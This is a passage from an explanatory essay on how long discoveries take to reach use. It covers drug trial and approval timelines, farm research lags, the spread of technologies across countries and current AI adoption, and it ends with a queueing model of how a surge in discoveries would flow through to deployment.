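| First synthesis of the drug | 11.5 years |
| First human trial | 8 years |

The synthesis figure is Christian Sternitzke's, from Morris and colleagues' table. The rows cover different drugs, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea of how long each step takes. Still, they suggest that scientists spend about as long working out what a drug should act on as they then spend developing it and testing it in trials. A faster way of finding molecules would not shorten the search for a target unless it also helped scientists understand diseases.

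### Where the time goes

Averages like these treat each stage as starting when the one before it ends. To allow for overlaps, Hanney and colleagues divided each of their seven British histories into parallel tracks, such as discovery research, human trials, reviews of the evidence, national policy and clinical practice. They counted the time on each track only until work began on the next one.

| Case | Discovery to first human research | Human research to first review of the evidence | Review to first policy | Policy to roll-out | Total years |
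|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, for high blood pressure | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, for schizophrenia | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aneurysms | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Bans on smoking near others | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Widespread ban on tobacco advertising | 12 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Talking therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Talking therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

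Human research took most of the time for the two drugs and for screening, while for smoking most of the time went on turning evidence into policy. The talking therapies were slow at almost every stage, including the last, because the National Health Service didn't have enough trained therapists and had to pay to train more. The seventh case, a service that treats schizophrenia early, took only 18 years, partly because officials adopted it before anyone had published a review of the evidence.

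"Roll-out" here means the start of a national effort to use a treatment, so the zeros for the two drugs don't mean that patients received them immediately.

Much of the time was well spent. Surgeons who find an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, can repair it before it bursts. But the operation is dangerous and some aneurysms would never have burst, so it took a large trial to show that screening would do more good than harm. Hanney and colleagues judged that avoidable delays were more common in the discovery track, including for amlodipine and both talking therapies, but they warn against generalising from seven cases.

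Company money seems to have helped once the drugs reached human trials. The maker of olanzapine prepared applications to regulators around the world as soon as it knew its large trials had succeeded. Researchers stopped a trial of amlodipine early because more patients were dying on the older treatment, and they published the results quickly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's treatment guidelines, then brought forward its next revision.

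NICE sped up one guideline by giving it priority. Hanney and colleagues point out that many delays are queues for research money, trial staff or a regulator's attention, and that moving one treatment to the front can push others back. Nobody knew at the time which treatment should have gone first, although it is easy to say in hindsight. More discoveries would make these queues longer unless the staff and money to handle them grew too.

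### How long trials and reviews take now

Drug companies test a new drug in three phases. Phase I checks its safety in a small group, phase II looks for signs that it works in patients, and phase III compares it with another treatment or a placebo in a larger trial. A regulator then reviews the results. For drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the review, a total of 10.5 years. The same paper cites a median of 8.3 years for trials of innovative drugs. The 10.5-year total appears to be a sum of averages, which would count any overlap between phases twice.

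Clinical development times vary widely, as do all the other lags. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median of 7.3 years among medicines for infectious diseases that European regulators approved in a ten-year period. Half took between 4.4 and 12.3 years. The fastest were two COVID-19 vaccines, at eight months. The antibiotic oritavancin took the longest, at more than 18 years, partly because its makers had trouble manufacturing it and an earlier applicant had withdrawn.

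Whether trials are getting longer depends on how far back one looks. Two American studies by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, included in Morris and colleagues' table, put the time from first human testing to approval at 8.2 years (published in 1991) and 7.5 years (published in 2003). McNamee and colleagues' median for 2010 to 2014 was 8 years. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but the times are similar across several decades, despite major changes in biology.

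More recent figures suggest a slight rise. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the industry's median at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug companies, blames slow recruitment of patients, long trials and idle time between trials.

Hediger and colleagues followed drugs approved between 2014 and 2024 from the first human trial to the point where public or private insurers agreed to pay. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports the medians:

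| Country | Whole period | Earliest approvals | Latest approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 years | 9.0 | 9.35 |
| France | 11.1 years | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Germany | 8.9 years | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Switzerland | 9.8 years | 9.4 | 10.05 |

The American increase is too small to be sure of, since each period's median lies within the other's margin of error. The French increase is larger and came mostly from slower decisions about payment. Trials took most of the time in all four countries. The study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show how long companies spent on those that failed.

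Regulators offer faster routes for important drugs, but in the United States the advantage has disappeared. Among the latest approvals, drugs on an expedited route took a median of 9.35 years, compared with 9.22 for drugs on the standard route. One possible reason is that expedited routes may save less time when most drugs use them. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that about three-quarters of the rare-disease drugs approved in the United States from 2020 to 2023 had used an expedited programme. Those drugs still spent less time in trials, with a median of 7.2 years compared with 8.2 for the rest.

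Regulatory review is now a small part of the wait. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 11.7 months in 2024 and has been rising slowly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Even if the agency could decide instantly, a typical drug would reach patients only about a year sooner. Other agencies have more room to improve. *FDA first to global follow-on* compared cancer drugs that received expedited approval from both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, and found median review times of 214 and 419 days, respectively. *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* reports that China cut its median review of foreign drugs from 532 days in 2010–2017 to 427 in 2018–2025, but those drugs still arrived more than three years after their American approval.

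Changing what regulators require could save more time than speeding up their reviews. Developers of AIDS drugs had some of the shortest development times on record because the FDA let them apply without completing large trials. In February 2026 the agency decided that one main trial, instead of the traditional two, would normally be enough for any new drug. Nearly all the drugs in these statistics went through trials planned under the old rule, so the effect won't be clear for years. Cancer drugs may offer an early indication, since regulators have long accepted single trials for them. In Hediger and colleagues' data, they took a median of 7.9 years in the United States, compared with 9.3 for all drugs. The drawback of requiring less evidence is that some approved drugs will turn out not to work.

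### From approval to routine care

Approval lets a company sell a drug, but most patients can't get it until an insurer or health service agrees to pay for it. The median wait from approval to that agreement was 5.8 months in Switzerland, 7.4 in Germany, 9.2 in the United States, 12.9 in France and 17.7 in England, according to *Time From Drug Approval to Reimbursement Longer in U.S. Than Some European Countries*. A year after approval, 74% of the drugs were covered in Germany and 37% in England.

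Across Europe the wait is longer, and it is growing. The European drug industry's trade association surveys 36 countries every year, and the research organisation OHE explains the latest results in *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?*. A medicine took an average of 607 days to become available after European approval, up from 509 in the 2019 report. The wait was 158 days in Germany and 1,110 in Romania. The industry has an interest in faster payment, but the larger problem with the average is that many medicines had not arrived at all. Of 168 recently approved medicines, the average country had 44%, compared with 54% in 2019, and Turkey had 5%. The average wait probably includes only medicines that did arrive, in which case the true wait is longer.

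Doctors also look to guidelines before they change their practice, and new treatments can now enter guidelines quickly. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* examined 22 new treatments that German cancer guidelines had added between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on phase III trials came an average of 1.7 years after the results. By contrast, Balas and Boren cite a 1992 study in which experts took 13 years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after trials had shown that they worked. Such a delay would be hard to imagine in cancer care today, but one treatment and one country's cancer guidelines are too little to prove a general improvement.

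Patients can get a treatment long after a guideline recommends it, or even before. In Khan and colleagues' five cases, the practice reached half of those eligible anywhere from 4 years before a guideline recommended it to 12 years after. Sometimes doctors don't wait for evidence either. According to Morris and colleagues, they gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine for 25 years to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, without evidence that it worked.

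## How long before research shows in productivity figures

Economists can measure the wait for deployment across a whole industry or country without tracking individual discoveries. They compare the amount of research done in past years with later productivity, and estimate how many years separate the two. The research totals include work that led nowhere, so the method avoids survivorship bias. But productivity rises for many reasons, and it is hard to isolate the effect of past research.

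### Adding up past research

The usual measure is multifactor productivity, which is output divided by the combined quantity of labour, land, machinery and other inputs. If farmers harvest 2% more from the same inputs, multifactor productivity rises by 2%.

Economists relate this to past research with a distributed-lag model, in which one year's research affects productivity over many later years. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, set out the standard version in two steps. The first adds up past research spending, R, to give a "knowledge stock", K:

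K(t) = w₀R(t) + w₁R(t−1) + w₂R(t−2) + …

The weights, w, measure how much a dollar of research contributes at each age to the stock of knowledge in use. For example, w₁₀ is the contribution that a dollar spent today will make ten years from now. Suppose the first four weights are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the rest are zero, and spending over the last four years was 100, 110, 120 and 130. This year's 130 adds nothing yet, so the stock is 0.2 × 120 + 0.5 × 110 + 0.3 × 100 = 109.

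The second step links the stock to productivity:

Productivity(t) = β₀ × K(t)^β₁

The exponent β₁ is called the elasticity. If it is 0.2, a 1% larger knowledge stock goes with about 0.2% higher productivity.

The weights should start near zero, because research and adoption take time, then rise, and eventually fall as knowledge goes out of use. For instance, wheat bred to resist a fungus loses its value when the fungus evolves.

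These lags start when somebody pays for the research, so they include the years of work before a discovery.

### Scientific papers and factories

In *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (1990), the economist James Adams measured research by scientific papers instead of spending. He built a stock of papers for each scientific field, giving older papers less weight. He then matched the fields to American manufacturing industries according to the scientists each industry employed, so chemistry papers counted heavily for an industry with many chemists and hardly at all for one with few.

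The stocks of scientific papers best explained productivity growth with a lag of roughly 20 years. For science that reached an industry through other industries, the lag was about 30 years.

A 20-year lag between research and productivity gains is plausible, since it is about twice the average wait for a first patent citation in biomedicine, and a patent comes well before widespread use. But the productivity data covered only about three decades, which is a short period for detecting a 20-year lag. Industries that employ many scientists also tend to do more research of their own, which could raise their productivity even if 20-year-old papers had no effect.

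### A century of farm records

Agriculture has much longer records. American federal and state governments have funded farm research since the 19th century, and estimates of farm productivity go back to 1880.

Economists who study farming generally find long lags, while those who study other industries mostly assume short ones. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) reviewed both literatures in *Slow Magic* and concluded that the long lags are closer to the truth for other industries too. They argue that research takes many years to affect productivity and then affects it for a long time.

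The standard model for industrial research, known as the geometric model, assumes that research has its full effect at once and that the effect then shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, usually 15%. Alston and Pardey cite a survey of 1,464 estimates of the returns to industrial research, 88% of which assumed no delay between spending and effect. In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) say this pattern would suit a car, which is at its best when new. They think research is more like a vineyard, which takes years to bear fruit and may then keep bearing it for decades.

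To model research whose effect on productivity builds and then fades, economists usually use a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a single peak. Alston, Pardey and two other economists tried 64 gamma curves on data from 48 states, using research spending from 1890 and productivity from 1949 to 2002. The best-fitting curve peaked in year 24, and most of the effect was over by year 35.

Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the rival models on long-run American farm data. They also preferred a gamma distribution of lags over 50 years, and rejected the models common in studies of industry and economic growth. They estimated the elasticity of farm productivity to the knowledge stock at 0.21, so doubling the stock would eventually raise productivity by about 16%. They also estimated that an extra dollar of research brings $18 in benefits.

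The estimated timing of the benefits depends heavily on the choice of curve. The figures below come from adding up the weights of three curves. The one that peaks at year 12 resembles the curve Wang and colleagues preferred in an early draft of their study.

| Lag model | Share of benefits within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, losing 15% a year | 83% | 97% | 99% |
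| Gamma, peak at year 12 | 26% | 71% | 92% |
| Gamma, peak at year 24 | 1% | 25% | 69% |

Under the first model, a government that cut research would notice the damage within a few years and could repair it about as quickly. Under the last, it might notice nothing wrong for a decade or more. In 2008, Alston and colleagues warned that growth in American farm productivity was already slowing, perhaps because research spending had grown more slowly since the 1970s. If so, even an immediate reform might not help much before the middle of this century.

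The assumed lag may also affect estimates of the return on research. The median annual rate of return was 56% among studies of farm research that allowed for lags of up to 10 years, and 19% among those that allowed for more than 40 years. The studies differ in other ways, so the lag may not explain the whole gap.

The lag also matters when judging whether science is becoming less productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find, because the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has slowed. Alston and Pardey accept both facts but object to comparing research with productivity at almost the same date. They also point out that if old knowledge goes out of use, a constant amount of research will eventually only replace what is lost. Productivity would then stop rising even if each researcher were as good as ever.

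### Hybrid corn from the first papers to the last fields

Hybrid corn shows how such long lags arise. Breeders knew by the 1870s that crossing different kinds of corn could produce more vigorous plants. In 1908 and 1909 George Shull, at a laboratory on Long Island, published a reliable way to do this. A breeder fertilises plants with their own pollen for several generations to get uniform "inbred" lines, then crosses two of the lines. But the inbred plants were too weak to produce enough seed to sell at a reasonable price. In 1917 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, overcame this problem by crossing two hybrids with each other, so that the seed grew on strong plants.

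The later dates come mostly from Alston and colleagues' timeline.

| Year | Event | Years since 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Jones develops the double cross | 9 |
| 1920 | First sale of hybrid seed, in Connecticut | 12 |
| 1933 | First commercial planting of a hybrid that does well across several states | 25 |
| 1936 | Hybrids cover 10% of Iowa's corn land | 28 |
| 1940 | Hybrids cover 90% of Iowa's corn land | 32 |
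| 1950 | Hybrids cover 80% of American corn land | 42 |
| 1960 | Hybrids cover nearly all of it | 52 |

Battelle's 25-year lag for hybrid corn ends in 1933. The lag would be half as long if it ended at the first sale, and nearly 20 years longer if it ended when most of the country's corn fields were planted with hybrids. A productivity model comes closest to measuring the longest of these lags, because the first sale, a few bags of seed in Connecticut, was too small to visibly affect the national harvest.

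Part of the delay after 1933 was time spent on further research. A corn hybrid bred for Iowa does poorly in Alabama, so experiment stations had to develop seed for each region before farmers there had anything worth buying.

American corn yields grew by 0.01% a year between 1866 and 1935, and then by about 3% a year until 2005. Hybrids account for only part of this growth, since fertiliser and machinery also contributed. But a model that put the greatest effect of Shull's work in 1908 would be badly wrong. Other corn research produced results sooner. Iowa's experiment station began its own inbreeding programme in 1922, only 18 years before hybrids covered most of the state. The weights in a distributed-lag model are an average over many such projects, some fast and some slow.

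Genetically engineered corn moved faster if the count starts in 1986, when scientists published the sequence of a bacterial gene that kills insects, rather than in 1901, when biologists discovered the bacterium. Farmers could buy corn containing the gene in 1997. By 2008 engineered varieties of all kinds, including corn that tolerates weedkiller, covered 80% of American corn land.

### Why many curves fit the same data

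The main objection to all these estimates is that research spending moves too smoothly to reveal the lag. American public spending on farm research grew by an average of 3.8% a year after inflation between 1889 and 2006. If it had grown by exactly 4% every year, spending n years ago would be R(t)/1.04ⁿ, and the knowledge stock would be

K(t) = R(t) × (w₀ + w₁/1.04 + w₂/1.04² + …)

For any set of weights, the sum in brackets is the same every year. The stock would therefore grow by 4% a year under any lag model, and every model would fit the productivity figures equally well. Only departures from steady growth in spending can help estimate the lag, and they are small compared with the trend.

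In *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*, Andersen (2019), who worked on the 48-state study that found the year-24 peak, calls the statistical evidence on the shape of the lag especially weak. The peak also depended on the form of the equation, moving to year 13 when the team related productivity directly to the knowledge stock instead of using logarithms of both. The team preferred the logarithmic version because it performed better statistically and agreed better with what they already believed.

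In an early version of Wang and colleagues' results, which Alston and Pardey reproduce, a gamma curve fit slightly better than a geometric model in which research works immediately, but only when the curve peaked early. The unexplained error was 0.074 for a gamma curve that peaks about 12 years after any initial waiting period, 0.077 for the geometric model, and 0.098 for a gamma curve that peaks around year 24. The estimated elasticity has since fallen, from 0.31 in that version to 0.28 in Wang, Alston and Pardey's 2023 draft and 0.21 in the published paper.

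One of the replies is statistical. Two series that both rise over time can look related when they aren't, so Wang and colleagues also tested for cointegration, which means that the series keep a stable relationship over the long run. In the early results, all four gamma models passed and the others failed. But the test provides little evidence about the general shape of the curve, because one of the failures was a trapezoid-shaped curve that Alston and Pardey describe as almost identical to the preferred gamma model.

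Their other reply is that economists should use what they know about how technology develops. The economist Zvi Griliches similarly suggested in 1979 choosing a plausible shape in advance instead of trying to estimate such fine details from the data. Alston and Pardey say this prior knowledge is decisive. For example, a new wheat variety takes 5 to 10 years to breed, and the average variety in American fields has been in use for about 10 more. Alston and colleagues infer an average lag of perhaps 15 to 25 years.

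This seems a good reason to reject any model in which farm research raises productivity immediately. It is a much weaker reason to prefer a peak effect at year 24 to one at year 12, because the histories of individual crops fit both.

A better way round the smoothness problem is to look for sudden changes in spending. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified all the significant postwar changes in research funding at five American federal agencies by the reasons behind them, so that they could study the effects of changes that were not simply responses to the state of the economy. According to the Dallas Fed, where Mertens works, productivity begins a steady and significant rise about eight years after an increase in non-defence research funding, and is still higher after at least 15 years. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy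 summarises the finding that a 1% increase in the government's accumulated research tends to raise national productivity by 0.2% after 8 to 15 years.

That is strong evidence against an immediate effect, and it covers the whole economy. But the result stops at about 15 years, so it can't show whether the effect peaks then or keeps growing for another decade.

Research paid for by companies may well raise productivity sooner. The economists Jean-Paul Chavas and Thomas Cox studied American farming with a method that did not fix the shape of the lag in advance. They found that private research had its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25, according to UW–Madison CALS, the University of Wisconsin's agriculture college. Companies have good reason to pay for work that is already close to a product, so the short lags in studies of industry may be partly right.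 Even so, most of those studies assume an immediate effect, and 5 to 10 years is much longer than that.

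## How long adoption takes after a technology first works

Part of the lag in the productivity figures comes after a technology works, while factories, hospitals and households are still adopting it. A technology may reach a country late, or arrive early but be little used. If a country's only telephone exchange serves its ministries, for example, the country has telephones but most of its people can't make a call.

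Researchers traditionally measured adoption as the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. Over time, that share usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Hybrid corn is the classic example. But this measure counts a farm with one tractor the same as a farm with ten. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S shape generally disappears once the measure includes how much of the technology each user has.

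### Dating arrival from the shape of a curve

The best-known estimate of how long a new technology takes to reach a country comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

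Comin and Hobijn did not look up when each technology arrived. They inferred it from later records of use, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. When a technology is new to a country, each improved version adds a lot to what people can do with it, so use climbs steeply. Later versions add proportionally less, and the curve flattens. Leaving out the adjustments for income, their equation is

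log(use) = a + b × year + c × log(year − T)

where T is the year of arrival and a reflects how much of the technology the country uses. The last term adds growth of c/(year − T) a year to the steady trend, b. That extra growth is five times as fast 2 years after arrival as it is 10 years after, so a curve that is still flattening quickly suggests a recent arrival.

An earlier version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains the procedure. They estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that both were the same everywhere. They then found the values of a and T that best fitted the data for each of the other countries. They estimate that steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

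These dates can't be taken literally, since Japan had steamships by the 1850s. Britain had the first regular railway service for goods and passengers in 1825, yet the 2008 figures imply that passenger rail took 106 years to arrive there. Passenger rail was one of the two technologies the equation fitted worst, and most of the other curves fit well. Even so, an estimated arrival date roughly summarizes how far a country's pattern of use trails the invention, and it may fall long after first use.

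Comin and Hobijn also discarded almost a third of their 1,278 estimates because the method had put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. These were all among the shortest lags, so dropping them may have made the average somewhat too long.

The lags vary widely. In the 2008 version, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. A tenth of the lags were 9 years or less, and a tenth were 101 years or more. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%. The average gives Nigeria the same weight as the United States, where the estimated lag was about 15 years for cars and 8 for personal computers.

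Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 46 for cars and 8 for the internet, and a technology invented ten years later arrived about 4.3 years faster. Some of this drop comes from limits in the data. The data ended in 2003 and Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of records from each country, so they could hardly have found a lag much longer than ten years for the internet, which they date from 1983. For cars the same limit was over a century, so it can't explain why they arrived so much faster than steamships. The trend can't continue for long, because at 4.3 years per decade the lag would reach zero for technologies invented about 20 years after the internet.

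### Quicker arrival, shallower use

Newer technologies have reached countries faster, but their use remains unequal. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, based on 25 technologies in 139 countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones, so the difference in lag between the two groups narrowed.

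The gap in depth of use between Western and non-Western countries widened for newer technologies. After allowing for income, the average country used a technology at 47% of the Western level. For non-Western countries, this relative depth fell by 0.5% with each later year of invention, so it was about 22% lower for a technology from 1950 than for one from 1900. The invention date explains only 11% of the variation in depth, so there are many exceptions. For instance, the gap was wider for cars than for the internet, which came a century later.

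Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in their use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, enough to halve a gap in 17 years. This can still be consistent with the finding above if poorer countries gradually narrow the gap in each technology but are eventually left with a larger one in newer technologies.

Depth of use probably has a large effect on living standards. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in the rest of the world grew 3.9-fold. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in arrival times and depth of use alone would have increased it 2.9-fold. In their model, late arrival accounts for most of the widening in the 19th century, and shallow use accounts for most of it in the 20th.

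*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the United Nations' intellectual property agency, extends this work to 31 technologies, adding clean energy and mobile networks. The technologies' average lag is 41 years. The table gives some of the results, with depth of use converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag | Depth of use, compared with advanced economies |
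|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

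The figure for electric cars mostly reflects when the data begin, which is 2010, exactly 37 years after the General Motors prototype that Fink and colleagues treat as the invention. The equation uses the logarithm of the years since arrival, so it can't place an arrival after the first year of data, and nearly all the estimates for electric cars cluster around that limit. The invention date is also debatable. Electric taxis were running in London and New York in the 1890s, and counting from then would add about 75 years.

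Fink and colleagues take the mobile network figures as a sign that poorer countries are starting to catch up in depth of use as well as arrival. But those figures include everyone within reach of a signal, even people who don't own a phone, so they measure something closer to arrival. Internet figures include only users, and they show that depth of use in poorer countries is still less than half that in advanced economies.

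### Power stations and phones

Energy researchers usually measure a longer interval, from invention to widespread use in the market. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that this took from 20 to almost 70 years for the energy supply technologies and energy-using products they studied. The UK Energy Research Centre puts the typical time for energy technologies at three to four decades, counting from early research.

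These figures depend on the threshold for widespread use. Rogan's *How long does energy innovation take?* sets it at 20% of the total market, and reports that some energy engineering students first guess that a new idea would get there in eight to ten years. In 2020, the International Energy Agency used a much lower threshold of 1% of the market in whichever country moved first. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports that the agency expected several new technologies, including long-haul electric trucks and carbon capture, to take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a prototype to that threshold. These are forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than the histories.

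Consumer products tend to spread faster than power plants. A summary of the Gross study on the website Resilience attributes this to the new infrastructure and habits that other technologies need, whereas a flat-screen television plugs into the same socket as the old one and shows the same programmes. The comparison rests on few cases. Gross writes in *Innovation in energy* that the review behind the study covered 14 innovations, only five of them in energy.

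How long equipment lasts probably matters too. Suppose every buyer chooses a new technology from the day it goes on sale, but nobody replaces old equipment until it wears out. If phones last 4 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of all phones will be the new kind after 2 years. If power stations last 40 years, replacing half of them will take 20 years. Gross and colleagues conclude that governments should try to speed up the deployment of existing technologies as well as research into new ones.

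### Why electric motors took forty years to change factories

Old equipment can delay a new technology even when the new machine is cheap. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained how this happened in American factories. Thomas Edison opened commercial power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

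In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built factories sturdy enough to hold the shafts and several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. They had to place machines where the shafts could drive them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

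At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, or used one motor for each group of machines, and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a light, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order of the work and cranes moving materials overhead. Workers could repair or move one machine without stopping the rest.

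But most of those gains required a new factory building as well as motors, and engineers, architects and managers had to learn how to design and run such factories. Few owners wanted to abandon a steam-powered building that still worked, so the change came first in new factories. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power stations opened, and David linked about half of the jump to the spread of electric motors. The price of electricity also contributed to the delay, because it had to fall before most factories would switch.

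### How jobs using new technology spread

Skills can also take decades to spread. Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this for recent technologies in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025). They identified phrases connected with these technologies in patents and companies' calls with investors, then searched for those phrases in American job advertisements.

Researchers traced 56% of the technologies with the most economic impact to two areas, Silicon Valley and the Northeast's corridor of cities. As a technology matured, employers elsewhere began to hire people to work with it, but the researchers estimate that these jobs take around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. The first jobs mostly went to highly skilled people. Later jobs required less skill on average and spread faster, while the most skilled jobs stayed concentrated for decades where the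 technology began.

The 50-year figure is a projection, since the records of online job advertisements cover less than two decades. Jobs are also an imperfect measure of use. A hospital can use a scanner without employing anyone who could build one, so its patients may benefit long before skilled jobs reach their town.

### Signing up for AI and relying on it

AI tools have reached users faster than most of these technologies did. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The internet took about five years to be as widely adopted as AI was in two, and personal computers took 20 years from the first mass-market model to reach most American homes. Appel and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the AI model Claude, point out that people can use AI without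 special training, by typing or speaking on devices they already own.

The two years cover only the last part of the wait, because they start from the release of finished chatbots in late 2022. Counting from Google's transformer paper would add another five years.

AI has also spread unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% does. Claude use is similarly uneven. Per working-age person, it is 4.6 times the world average in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria.

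Signing up is also a poor measure of deployment. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 40% of workers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 19% used it a few times a week or more, and 8% used it daily. In the summer of 2025, just under 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The two surveys are compatible because most firms are small and employees often try AI tools that their employer hasn't adopted. Daily use is a better guide to deployment than occasional use, although both have probably risen since.

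Some of the remaining obstacles resemble those in David's factories. Appel and colleagues found that businesses need to give Claude the right background information for complex tasks, and suggest that some will first have to modernise their data and reorganise at considerable cost. Unlike the electric motor, AI may be able to do some of this work itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could speed up its own spread if it takes over from the skilled workers who figure out how to use a new technology.

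Programmers adopted AI especially quickly. GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. Four years later, 51% of professional developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, said they used AI tools every day. A programmer can add an assistant to existing software in minutes, test the code it produces and delete anything that fails.

Even daily use doesn't prove that a tool helps. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. The trial was small and today's models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about AI's benefits now. But it shows that adoption figures can rise before the benefits arrive.

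AI for diagnosing patients has spread more slowly. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. American doctors did not get a standard billing code for such tests until 2021. A study of a large insurance claims database found only about 15,000 claims for these tests by the middle of 2023, although more than 35 million Americans have diabetes. Clinics had to buy cameras, train staff and arrange for a specialist to see the patients whose tests found disease.

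Doctors were quicker to use AI for other work. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. The most common use was writing notes and billing records, which a doctor can check before signing, but only 21% of doctors used it for that.

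## What a sudden rise in discoveries would do to later deployment: a calculation

Suppose AI increased the number of useful discoveries made each year tenfold, starting next year. How soon people noticed would depend on the lags between discovery and deployment. These might stay the same, the early stages might speed up, or the extra discoveries might have to queue for testing. The calculations below compare these three cases. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows whether the increase will be tenfold. Most of the lags used here come from medicine, which has the best data.

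### If lags stay as they are

Suppose scientists have long made 100 useful discoveries a year, meaning discoveries that people will eventually deploy. The lag from discovery to deployment follows the same distribution every year, and F(t) is the share of lags that are t years or shorter. Then the rate of useful discoveries jumps to k times its old level and stays there.

- Before the jump, 100 discoveries reach deployment each year. Some are recent and some are decades old, but every earlier year produced the same number, so together they add up to 100.
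- At t years after the jump, discoveries that reach deployment with a lag of less than t years must date from after the jump. There are k times as many of these as before, or 100 × k × F(t).
- Discoveries with longer lags date from before the jump, so their number is still 100 × (1 − F(t)).
- Adding the two groups and dividing by the original 100 gives deployment as a multiple of its old rate:

1 + (k − 1) × F(t)

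Discoveries that nobody ever uses make no difference, provided they remain the same share of the total.

The formula is a special case of a queueing theory result from *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, a 1993 paper by Eick, Massey and Whitt. *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (Sonenberg, Volodina and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to prisons in England and Wales. The rate at which people leave prison is an average of past entry rates, weighted by how common each length of stay is. If courts suddenly jailed ten times as many people, releases would rise slowly, starting with those on short sentences.

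The result assumes that how long each person stays doesn't depend on how many others arrive, and that nobody waits for a cell. These assumptions suit prisons because they can't turn people away, but hospitals that run drug trials can, so limited capacity needs a separate calculation.

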